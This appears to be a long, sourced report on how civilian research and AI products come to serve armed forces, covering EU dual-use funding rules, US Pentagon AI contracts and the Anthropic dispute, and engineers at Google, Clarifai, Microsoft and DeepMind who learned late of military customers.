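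The European Parliament has not settled its position. In March 2026 Ehler, who leads its work on the regulation, proposed that all defence research be funded from the separate European Competitiveness Fund, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ITRE Committee presents draft reports on FP10 proposal* (2026). The industry and research committee adopted its position on 10 November by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, and asked for a budget of €200 billion. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that the full Parliament still has to approve the mandate and that talks with member states can start only once those states have also agreed on funding. Parliament was still debating the EU's long-term budget in late November, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). If Parliament follows Ehler's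 draft, negotiators will have to settle whether the EIC may fund defence-only work after 2027.

### Whether the civil–military division is artificial

Zaharieva defended the change by saying that the division between civil and defence applications is "very often artificial" and that research could make Europeans safer. Supporters point to the war in Ukraine. Nikos Loutas, NATO's director of innovation, told a conference in September 2025 that most innovation now comes from civilian companies and researchers, and that the war had shown how quickly and cheaply armies could adapt it, Science|Business reported.

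CESAER's *Clarifying and optimising civil, dual-use and defence research and innovation* (2026), a paper from an association of science and technology universities, defends the civil-only rule but agrees that virtually all frontier science and advanced technology in strategic fields could have both civil and military uses. The rule applies to a project's focus and has never required a technology to have only civil uses. The Commission's guidance also allows generic technologies. The overlap in possible uses is therefore not enough to show that the rule is unworkable.

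The rule does exclude projects openly intended for both uses. The researchers on STEADFAST, the Dutch drone project whose title mentions both military and first-responder operations, could hardly declare an exclusively civil focus. They could remove the military half of the title, but their application would then describe their aims less fully. Zaharieva's argument is strongest for projects like this.

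Another argument for opening the programme is that Europe struggles to turn research into products. The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) previews a study for the European Parliament that urges the EU to prioritise dual-use technologies in its next budget. Nadine Whelpton, who co-wrote the study, says that Europe has one of the highest concentrations of quantum researchers but holds around 10% of quantum patents, compared with about 49% for the United States. She says the main barrier is a shortage of risk capital for growing companies. That shortage is a stronger reason to invest in companies through the EIC than to remove the civil-only rule from every university grant.

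Universities object mainly to how a military aim would change research. René Repasi, a centre-left member of Parliament, similarly warns of confidentiality requirements, limits on researchers from other countries and more bureaucracy. In Science|Business' *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*, he adds that the EU treaties bar the EU budget from directly funding member states' defence spending, and that dual-use funding does so indirectly. Some governments that support the change also have practical concerns. According to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*, a Romanian official wanted agreements to specify who must obtain export licences and which parts of a project are classified.

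The universities propose different solutions. EUA wants clearly identified dual-use calls and strong safeguards, especially for basic research. The Guild, a network of research universities, would keep defence research out of the programme but allow dual-use work as a "carefully governed exception", mostly for more mature technologies, according to ERA Portal Austria's *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research* (2026). CESAER would keep the programme's civil focus but place projects on a scale of "defence-proximity", based on the research, its context and the partners. Projects with little connection to defence would stay open, and restrictions would increase as projects came closer to military use.

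A scale like CESAER's would describe STEADFAST better than a choice between "civil" and "military". But it would be harder to apply consistently, because universities that use similar scales generally rely on expert judgement and keep many of their methods internal. CESAER also suggests that funders state in each call whether export controls are likely to apply. This would be simpler and would help applicants whether or not the civil-only rule changes.

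A prospective researcher could learn more about a project from a dedicated dual-use call than under the present rule, because applicants would have a reason to describe its military aims instead of leaving them out. In open calls, researchers could learn less, because they could no longer infer a civil aim from the programme's name and the project might have no other label to indicate its purpose.

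### What a classification says about later customers

None of these tests covers all four questions about purpose.

| Test | What decides the result | Question it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance thresholds | Measurable features, such as frame rate | What someone could use it for |
| Exceptions to "specially designed" | Mostly what developers knew, or where else the part is used | What its makers designed it for |
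| US clauses on defence-funded development | The defence contract | Who pays |
| Checks on buyers and uses | What the exporter knows about one sale | Who uses the result |
| EU cyber-surveillance clause | Design for covert monitoring, and the risk of abuse | Design aim and use, military or not |
| Civil-only rule | The focus stated in the proposal | What its makers designed it for |

The first test is the easiest to repeat, since two inspectors should measure the same frame rate, but they learn the least from it about the people involved. The checks on buyers come closest to identifying a military customer, but they apply only to a particular export and are limited to what the seller knows.

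A thermal camera's classification under 6A003 indicates something about its detector and frame rate, but it would be the same whether the customers were all building inspectors or all armies. An EAR99 classification doesn't guarantee civilian use either, because armies also buy office chairs and ordinary laptops. An export notice in a job advertisement may concern only the technology that the new employee will handle.

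A firm does not need an export licence to sell to its own country's armed forces at home. A US company could sell its entire output to the US Army without changing the camera's classification or adding a foreign buyer to its licence records. An engineer who wants to know about military customers can learn more from records of individual sales than from the classification, and export paperwork is only part of those records.

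## How a product's customers change, from contracts and company policies

Contracts can show domestic military customers that export records miss, and many technology firms publish rules on what customers may do with their products. Both are dated, so researchers can check whether an engineer joined a firm before or after its first military customer. At the leading US developers of general-purpose AI models, many engineers joined before the company had a military customer. These companies built their models for the public and for businesses, but by May 2026 several had agreed to let the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, run the models on its classified networks.

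### Limits that Google and OpenAI published and then removed

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The principles listed applications that the company would not pursue. OpenAI's early usage policy had a broader ban, which prohibited customers from using its models for "military and warfare".

| Date | Company | What changed |
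|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Pledges not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Drops the ban on "military and warfare" but still forbids customers to harm people or develop weapons |
| February 2025 | Google | Removes the list of applications it would not pursue |
| July 2025 | Both | The Department of Defense announces prototype agreements with them and two other firms |
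| February 2026 | OpenAI | Agrees to the use of its models on classified networks |
| May 2026 | Both | The Department names them among eight firms with agreements for classified networks |

Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, which lasted until February 2025, did not rule out all military work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes the old wording, which ruled out technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. A database or a language model has no such principal purpose. Google also said in 2018 that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Someone who joined in 2019 thinking that Google had given up military work would have misread the pledge.

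Google attributed the change to global competition over AI. It argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. OpenAI said in 2024 that some national-security uses, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, fitted its mission.

A usage policy is good evidence of what a company allowed on a particular date. It is a much weaker guide to the following years, because the company can rewrite it without asking customers or staff. Even if the policy stays the same, an engineer can learn from it which uses are permitted but not who the customers are.

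### The prototype agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Elon Musk's company xAI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself, for a variety of missions (CDAO, 2025). The office's head, Doug Matty, mentioned warfighting as well as intelligence and business systems. Google described the work more vaguely, as using agentic AI "across enterprise systems" to bring innovation and efficiency.

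The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. It published its findings in September 2026. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses included logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

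The Department had already announced that warfighting was included, but only the contracts showed how closely the companies' own staff would work with the armed forces. An information-sharing clause in all four agreements allowed the companies to receive test data for military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and the Department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on its AI strategy and brief it on how well their models performed and what future models might do. Google was also to brief it on how adversaries use AI.

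Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would take part in tabletop exercises that simulate real-world situations. The companies would also forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this gave them a conflict of interest. She would prefer independent assessments.

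The Department hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, concluded that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published clauses are strong evidence of close collaboration, but weaker evidence that the engineers worked on systems for killing, since an "autonomous system" could be an armed drone or a driverless supply truck.

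They also leave open which models the companies would refine. If a company makes a separate military version, its engineers working on the commercial version are still doing civilian work. If the improvements go into the model that everyone uses, some of its development has a military aim, and the engineers who work on the rest might not know.

The $200 million was a ceiling. When the Department made OpenAI's award, it committed $1,999,998, about 1% of the maximum, from its RDT&E accounts. According to HigherGov, a commercial database of US government contracts, the agreement's possible end date has since moved from June 2026 to June 2027. This money would count as military in spending statistics, while most of what OpenAI had already spent on creating its models would count as private R&D.

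### Agreements for classified networks

The companies' prototypes became the basis for tools on the Department's classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. Currier (2026), in *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work*, quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's model was initially the only one available on them. OpenAI signed an agreement for these networks on 27 February 2026, and Google and xAI reached theirs soon after.

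On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Anthropic was excluded (DefenseScoop, 2026). The eight include chip and cloud computing suppliers as well as model developers, so the new military users affected engineers in several kinds of work.

According to the Department, the companies agreed to "any lawful use" of their technology. In January, defence secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put this phrase into every contract for AI services. Taken alone, the phrase means that the law, not the supplier's usage policy, limits what the Department may do with the technology. If Congress or the courts later allowed a new form of surveillance, the contract would allow it too, without being amended.

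OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's signed agreement also contains restrictions, which prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), however, concludes that the wording ultimately permits anything the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate if the restrictions forbid only what the law already forbids. The released copy does not show whether this is the case, because the Department blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section.

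In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The xAI and Google papers it had received contained no oversight section, but those companies' classified-network agreements may have one.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February also provides for company engineers to work alongside government employees, helping them install and use the system. These engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the commands that run US military operations. The same job would be ordinary customer support at a bank, but an engineer at a military command would see clearly who uses the system and perhaps what they use it for.

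A developer without staff on site may see very little of how a customer uses its product. The best-documented case is Anthropic's, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic limited the Department's usage only by contract, with no technical means of enforcing the limits and no direct view of what the Department did with the model.

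The Department gives two main reasons for wanting these terms. The first is that defence software should be available for "all lawful purposes", according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The second is that the Department does not want to depend on one supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, whoever made it, because the leading developer can change from month to month. OpenAI says its tools support legitimate national-security work, such as cyber defence. Google described its earlier agreement as a way to help the Department with defence challenges.

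### Anthropic's dispute with the Department

Anthropic was an established military supplier when the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025. The company's policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had fewer restrictions than the policy for commercial customers, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning here the use of AI to kill without human control. An engineer who knew Anthropic only for refusing the Department's terms could easily have underestimated how much military work it accepted.

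In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to the Department's staff. The Department asked Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Michael. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. The company also held that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The main disagreement over "any lawful use" was whether the law was a sufficient limit, as the Department believed.

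Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

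Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next day President Trump accused the company of trying to force the Department to obey its terms of service, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic. On 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

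Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Department had acted under two different laws. The results so far point in opposite directions.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. The Department's original risk assessment had assumed that Anthropic could reach its models through a back door after delivery. The Department no longer relied on this, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become increasingly hostile in the press. Lin accepted that the Department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal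 retaliation* reports that the government said it would appeal.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Department on 25 September in the case concerning a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job and that he had stayed within his authority.

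On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November, and for now the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

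The lawsuits are about how the Department may treat a supplier, so they will not decide whether the two prohibitions were wise or whether other companies should adopt them. They do show that a supplier's published limits are partly a bargaining position. The Department worked under Anthropic's limits for months, and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, before deciding they were unacceptable. An applicant who read the policy in the summer of 2025 would have had no sign that the Department would soon demand its removal.

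Anthropic's refusal of a contract term also helped bring military users to models that engineers at OpenAI and xAI had worked on. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the Department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including all the work that Palantir supports on Maven, a military data-analysis system. He said Maven users now had newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

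### Project Nimbus and general cloud services

A product can also reach an army through a contract that covers a whole government. In 2021 the Israeli government chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. Israel's finance ministry announced at the time that the defence establishment would be among the users.

Cloud customers rent storage, processing power and ready-made software, such as tools that label images or transcribe speech. A health ministry and a defence ministry can use the same tools unchanged, and the engineers who maintain them may never learn which government departments have signed up.

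Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Time magazine reported in April 2024 that Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud. It also described a draft contract under which Google would charge the ministry more than $1 million for consulting, so that more of the ministry's units could use Google's automation tools. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because Google's statement is about the kind of work rather than the customer, and a defence ministry also has payrolls and maintenance records.

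Google signed the Nimbus contract while its 2018 pledge was still in force. The pledge restricted the purposes for which Google would design or deploy AI. Renting general services to a government did not obviously break it, even if a defence ministry was one of the users. The Guardian reported in 2025, based on leaked documents, that the contract forbids Google and Amazon to suspend or restrict Israel's use of the services, even if that use breaks their ordinary terms. If so, neither company could rely on its usage policy the way Anthropic tried to.

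The American prototype agreements pay for development with a stated military purpose. Under Nimbus, by contrast, engineers can keep designing for entirely civilian purposes while a defence ministry joins the product's users. The finance ministry disclosed this change in its announcement on the first day, but examining the product would not reveal it.

### Drafts, subcontracts and actual use

It can be hard to tell even which version of a contract is in force. One document The Intercept received described national security versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI said that the document was the Department's draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the final agreement left it out.

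The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, retracted that hours later, and said some days afterwards that it was not the final text. Neither side supplied the correct version. The corresponding part of the 27 February agreement is fully redacted, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its interpretation should be read with some care, but the lawsuit does not affect the documents' wording. The safest conclusion is that the Department wanted such models at some point, but it remains unproven that OpenAI ever agreed to supply them.

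The Department also redacted the descriptions of work later added to the prototype agreements, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. The agreements are "other transactions", which follow different rules from ordinary federal contracts. Jack Poulson, a journalist who covers military technology, reports that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site.

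Subcontracts are a larger gap, because The Intercept's files cover only agreements made directly between the Department and the four developers. But the Department obtained Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and defence contractors built Claude into their own products or used it to create them. An engineer at a developer could therefore read all of her employer's contract with the Department and still not learn of a sale that a partner had made.

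Even a complete set of contracts would show only what the parties agreed to, and actual use can be greater or smaller. In March 2026, after Hegseth's ban, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. This did not necessarily break the Department's rules, because staff had 180 days to remove the software. But neither the announced ban nor the cancelled contract reliably showed which software was in use at the time. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

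Actual use can also fall short of what an announcement suggests. When one US official spoke to Vincent, the Department had contracts with most of the leading developers, but the official was paying to use a competitor's product, Claude, at home. The official said that 20 minutes with Claude could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not yet allow the official to build agents or connect the models to an email inbox.

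## What engineers knew when hired and when they found out

A contract can show when a company took on a military customer, but not when its engineers found out. The evidence for that comes from the engineers' interviews and letters, and from their employers' replies. The best-documented accounts concern Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft, and Clarifai, an image-recognition start-up. Most begin with someone taking an ordinary civilian job.

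### Project Maven at Google

Project Maven started in April 2017, when the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, approved a plan to use AI to analyse video from military drones. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, describes the demonstration that impressed Work. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, had paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model marked one kind of object with a white dot.

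Cukor turned to technology firms because Work wanted software in the field by the end of the year. Google and Clarifai joined as subcontractors to ECS Federal, the prime contractor. Google's part began in late 2017, according to The Intercept. Its software labelled buildings and other objects in drone images to help Air Force analysts identify targets. This was ordinary object detection, so engineers could do it without a military background.

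Google told staff that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million, so most of the thousands who later protested presumably worked on something else. Staff who joined before 2017 could not have asked about Maven at an interview, because it did not exist. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to the project in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, and many engineers came to fear that the software would single out people to kill. In March 2018 The Intercept and Gizmodo made Google's role public. In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* reports that some objectors on the staff had learned of it from those articles.

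Thousands of employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". Gizmodo reported that dozens resigned, while other reports said several. Google played the contract down, but leaks showed that executives thought it could grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defence work. On 1 June 2018 the company said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. It also published its AI principles that June.

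Google's work remained in Maven for a time after the decision. In early 2019 a senior vice president, Kent Walker, told staff that another firm would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Kraus adds that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, which a different company now maintained, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. An engineer who had helped write those algorithms, and who stayed at Google because it was leaving Maven, might not have known that the military kept using her work for most of another year.

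Maven's purpose also grew. The team sent its first software to Somalia in 2017, where special forces found it so unhelpful that they disconnected it. By 2020 a US Army corps was testing how Maven's newer platform could help directly with targeting, and in 2022 the same corps used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine. Cukor did not begin to build that platform until 2018, so an honest briefing in 2017 could have described software for watching drone video but could hardly have described the platform.

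### What Clarifai told its staff

Liz O'Sullivan started work at Clarifai in about 2017. Part of her job was to explain its software to customers, according to NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*. Websites used the software to find nudity, and doctors used it to spot diseases. Soon after she joined, the company won its Maven contract. Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* reports that about ten people worked on it. The chief executive, Matt Zeiler, offered them financial incentives and warned that they might have to work through holidays. At first they sat in a windowless room with covered glass doors, and O'Sullivan would walk past wondering what they were doing.

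Former employees told NPR that over the following months word spread that the customer was the Department of Defense. An email to the project's staff then mentioned Maven by name. In June 2018 Amy Liu, who worked on the project, complained to the Department about an alleged security breach and described the work in an interview with Wired. Zeiler replied the next day with Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018). He denied that any government or customer information had been at risk, and said the aim was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians.

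In January 2019, O'Sullivan wrote to Zeiler and the whole staff, asking, "Are you going to let us know who we're selling our stuff to?" A week later, she says, he told a staff meeting that the company's technology would probably end up in weapons, including autonomous ones. Zeiler does not deny this. He told NPR that the technology would protect American soldiers and make weapons more accurate, and so reduce civilian casualties. She resigned the day after the meeting.

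Zeiler and some of his former staff disagree about what the project team knew. He says he briefed everyone he asked to take part, before they had written "a single line of code". Three former employees told Bloomberg that at first he did not fully explain the project, even to the people working on it. One project worker told NPR that many in the room were not entirely clear what the software was for.

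According to Zeiler in Clarifai's 2018 statement, the project team learned "the nature of the work", while the company as a whole heard of a "government initiative". O'Sullivan could therefore have listened to the announcement without realising that the customer was military, since a government might want image recognition for flood maps. The statement does not include the date or wording of the project team's briefing. Zeiler may have named the customer without saying much about how it would use the software, in which case both sides could be remembering accurately, but outsiders cannot tell without a record of the briefing.

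Accounts of an earlier discussion also conflict. Some years before Bloomberg's report, Clarifai's staff discussed whether to accept pornography companies and armed forces as customers. Three people who knew of the discussion told Bloomberg that the company decided to avoid both, but Zeiler says he never ruled out military work. If the three are right, an applicant who asked about military work at the time could have received a truthful "no" that was out of date by the summer of 2017.

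Clarifai also said that Maven used the same version of its software that any business could buy. That is hard to reconcile with ten people working in a closed room, unless they were adapting the software to drone footage, which would fit the statement's mention of "capabilities developed" on the project. If both parts of the statement are true, engineers who improved the standard product for online shops were also helping Maven, though they never entered the room and nobody had any reason to brief them.

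### The crowd workers who labelled images

Google got some of the labelled images for training Maven's software through Figure Eight, a San Francisco company that split the work of marking objects in images among online workers. Gizmodo reports that such platforms could pay as little as $1 an hour.

These workers knew less than anyone else connected with Maven. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the US military. A former worker said people were usually told why they were doing a task, such as helping machines recognise a product, but not which company would get the data. Pleskow's account is unusually good evidence because he worked for the firm and was not criticising it.

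Figure Eight, Google and ECS Federal all stood between a Figure Eight worker and the Department of Defense. If a worker asked who the customer was and Figure Eight answered, it might have named only Google. Aerial pictures would have been a clue that the work was military, but map makers and rescue services use them too.

The Intercept reported the story in February 2019, just before Google's contract ended. Even a worker who read the article could not easily have known whether the boxes she had drawn were for Maven. Neither Google nor Figure Eight answered Gizmodo's questions.

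### Microsoft's cloud and the Israeli military

Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021, after a computer science degree. He told In These Times that he had thought it "one of the lesser evil big tech companies". He worked on Azure, the company's cloud service. The Israeli military was an Azure customer and used the service during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Nasr says he had not known that his work was contributing to that war.

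Nasr knew of at least some of this by May 2024, when he and several colleagues formally launched the No Azure for Apartheid campaign. They demanded that Microsoft stop selling cloud and AI services to the Israeli military and government and disclose its ties to them, according to The New Arab's *Ex-Microsoft employees expose company's role in Gaza genocide* (2025). In October 2024 he organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and the company dismissed him the next day. Microsoft declined to give details, citing privacy and confidentiality, in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes.

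Some staff found out only when more documents leaked. Ibtihal Aboussad, a speech-to-text engineer, had been at Microsoft for three years when she read about the Israeli contracts in early 2025, according to Middle East Eye's *Inside the campaign to end Microsoft's collaboration with the Israeli army*. She says the company had presented jobs in its AI division as a way to help people with disabilities. In an email to colleagues quoted by Gizmodo, she wrote that she "was not informed that Microsoft would sell my work" to the Israeli military. The reports do not trace her code to a particular military task. But software that captions a lecture for a deaf student can also transcribe an intercepted phone call, and the engineer who wrote it would see no difference between the two uses.

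Nasr makes a more serious claim in *Meet the fired Microsoft employees challenging the company's complicity* (Arria, 2025). He says colleagues abroad had to answer technical support requests from the Israeli military, which used false names to hide where the requests came from. If so, an engineer could have helped a military customer directly without recognising it. However, Nasr is repeating what colleagues told him and offers no documents.

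Microsoft's account changed as it investigated. In May 2025 it acknowledged providing AI services to the Israeli military for the war, but said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza (OPB's *Microsoft fires employee who interrupted CEO's speech* (2025)). In August The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone call recordings obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank.

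In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that a new review had found evidence supporting parts of this report. The evidence concerned the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it had disabled some services to one of the ministry's units. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued. The September finding does not strictly contradict the one in May, since storing phone calls is different from choosing targets, but staff who had relied on the earlier statement would have had good reason to feel misled.

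Smith also explained that Microsoft had known so little because its reviewers read the company's own records, such as accounts and emails, and never opened the customer's files. He thanked The Guardian, which had sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. In 2021, a frank recruiter could have told Nasr whether Israel's defence ministry was a customer, but not what the ministry would be storing three years later.

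*Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026) reports that Microsoft finished its review in June 2026 and announced stricter human-rights checks on its work with national security agencies. Adelson (2026) reports in the Hebrew article *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* that the company would also open new channels for employees to report concerns. Nasr had complained that when a colleague tried to report the Israeli military through an existing phone line, the call went to voicemail.

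### Sofia Liguori and the other DeepMind resignations

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in May 2023, with a background in theoretical physics and in AI for video games. She worked on routing power through the electricity grid more efficiently, which could reduce carbon emissions. No military use of that work comes up in her interviews. She objected to her employer's other business, namely Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with the Israeli government, and later Google's agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

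Liguori knew "nothing" of Nimbus when she joined, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Israel had announced the contract two years earlier, and in 2022 The Intercept had published leaked training materials on the AI tools it covered. Liguori became more aware of Nimbus while on maternity leave, and after returning to work in August 2025 she wrote to her team about it. A senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting. Others at DeepMind had objected to military contracts before her, in an internal letter that TIME reported on in 2024.

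Her case is therefore better evidence that a new recruit can miss a public contract than that Google hid one. But even a careful applicant in 2023 would have missed a part known only to those involved in the negotiations. In October 2025, leaked documents revealed that Google and Amazon had agreed to alert Israel with a secret code if a court or police force in another country ordered them to hand over Israel's data.

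Before Google signed the Pentagon agreement in April 2026, more than 600 employees asked it in a letter to refuse classified military work. Over 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the engineer, Liguori, stopped working the day after the agreement became public. She used up her sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

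Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including a check against its AI principles, and that staff have safe ways to raise concerns (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). Google also described the Pentagon agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. An employee watching for new military customers would not have found one, because the customer was the same and only the permitted uses had grown.

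Two other departures that year had less to do with missing information. Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, knew that Google was considering the agreement and tried to change its terms. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted the company would not sign, and that he left after it did. In Transformer he argues that the contract appears to violate a pledge that Google's AI leaders had taken. René Mayrhofer, who held a senior post in security for Google's Android phones, resigned over the same contract, although his own job was still civilian. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that he called his departure "unavoidable", and TelecomLive's *Google promised never to build AI weapons* adds that he accused Google's leaders of abandoning their ethical principles.

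### Who is missing from these accounts

Almost everyone quoted here objected to the work, and many had resigned or lost their jobs. People who knew about a military contract and approved of it seldom have a reason to call a journalist. NPR found that plenty of Clarifai's staff were comfortable with Maven. The objectors told Bloomberg that they could not say how many colleagues agreed with them. A Clarifai manager mentioned an internal poll with a positive result but gave no figures. These accounts can show that civilian work is sometimes put to military use, but not how many engineers this has happened to or how many of them minded.

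Manson's book also includes supporters of the project. After a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team believed they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. That is a guess, since nobody used the software in the strike, but it shows that some engineers see the same work as a way to save lives.

Legal agreements keep other people quiet. Liu told Bloomberg that her settlement barred her from giving an interview, and every Clarifai employee had signed a confidentiality agreement. Google's UK employees accepted a lifetime ban on disparaging the company. In November 2026, after Liguori had spoken out anyway, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the ban against former employees who criticised it.

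The accounts also cover only projects that became public. If a company keeps a military project secret from its staff and nobody leaks it, the engineers still think their work is civilian and have nothing to report. The Figure Eight workers were nearly in this position. The published cases may therefore understate how often engineers do not know that their work is military, in addition to overstating how strongly engineers feel because of the bias towards objectors.

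### Five routes from a civilian job to military support

Engineers in these accounts ended up supporting armed forces, or working for a company that did, in five main ways.

| Route | How it works | Main accounts | Could disclosure at hiring have closed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed purpose | Managers know that a project is military, but some staff do not | Google's staff before March 2018; Clarifai's project team, if the former employees are right | Yes, for people who join after the project starts |
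| Subcontracting | Other firms stand between the worker and the military customer | Figure Eight's crowd workers | Yes, if every firm passes the customer's name down |
| Shared infrastructure | An army rents the same service as everyone else | Nasr | Partly: the customer's name, but not its later uses |
| Sale of an existing product | A company sells software it built for civilians to an army | O'Sullivan; Aboussad | Only if the sale has already happened or is planned |
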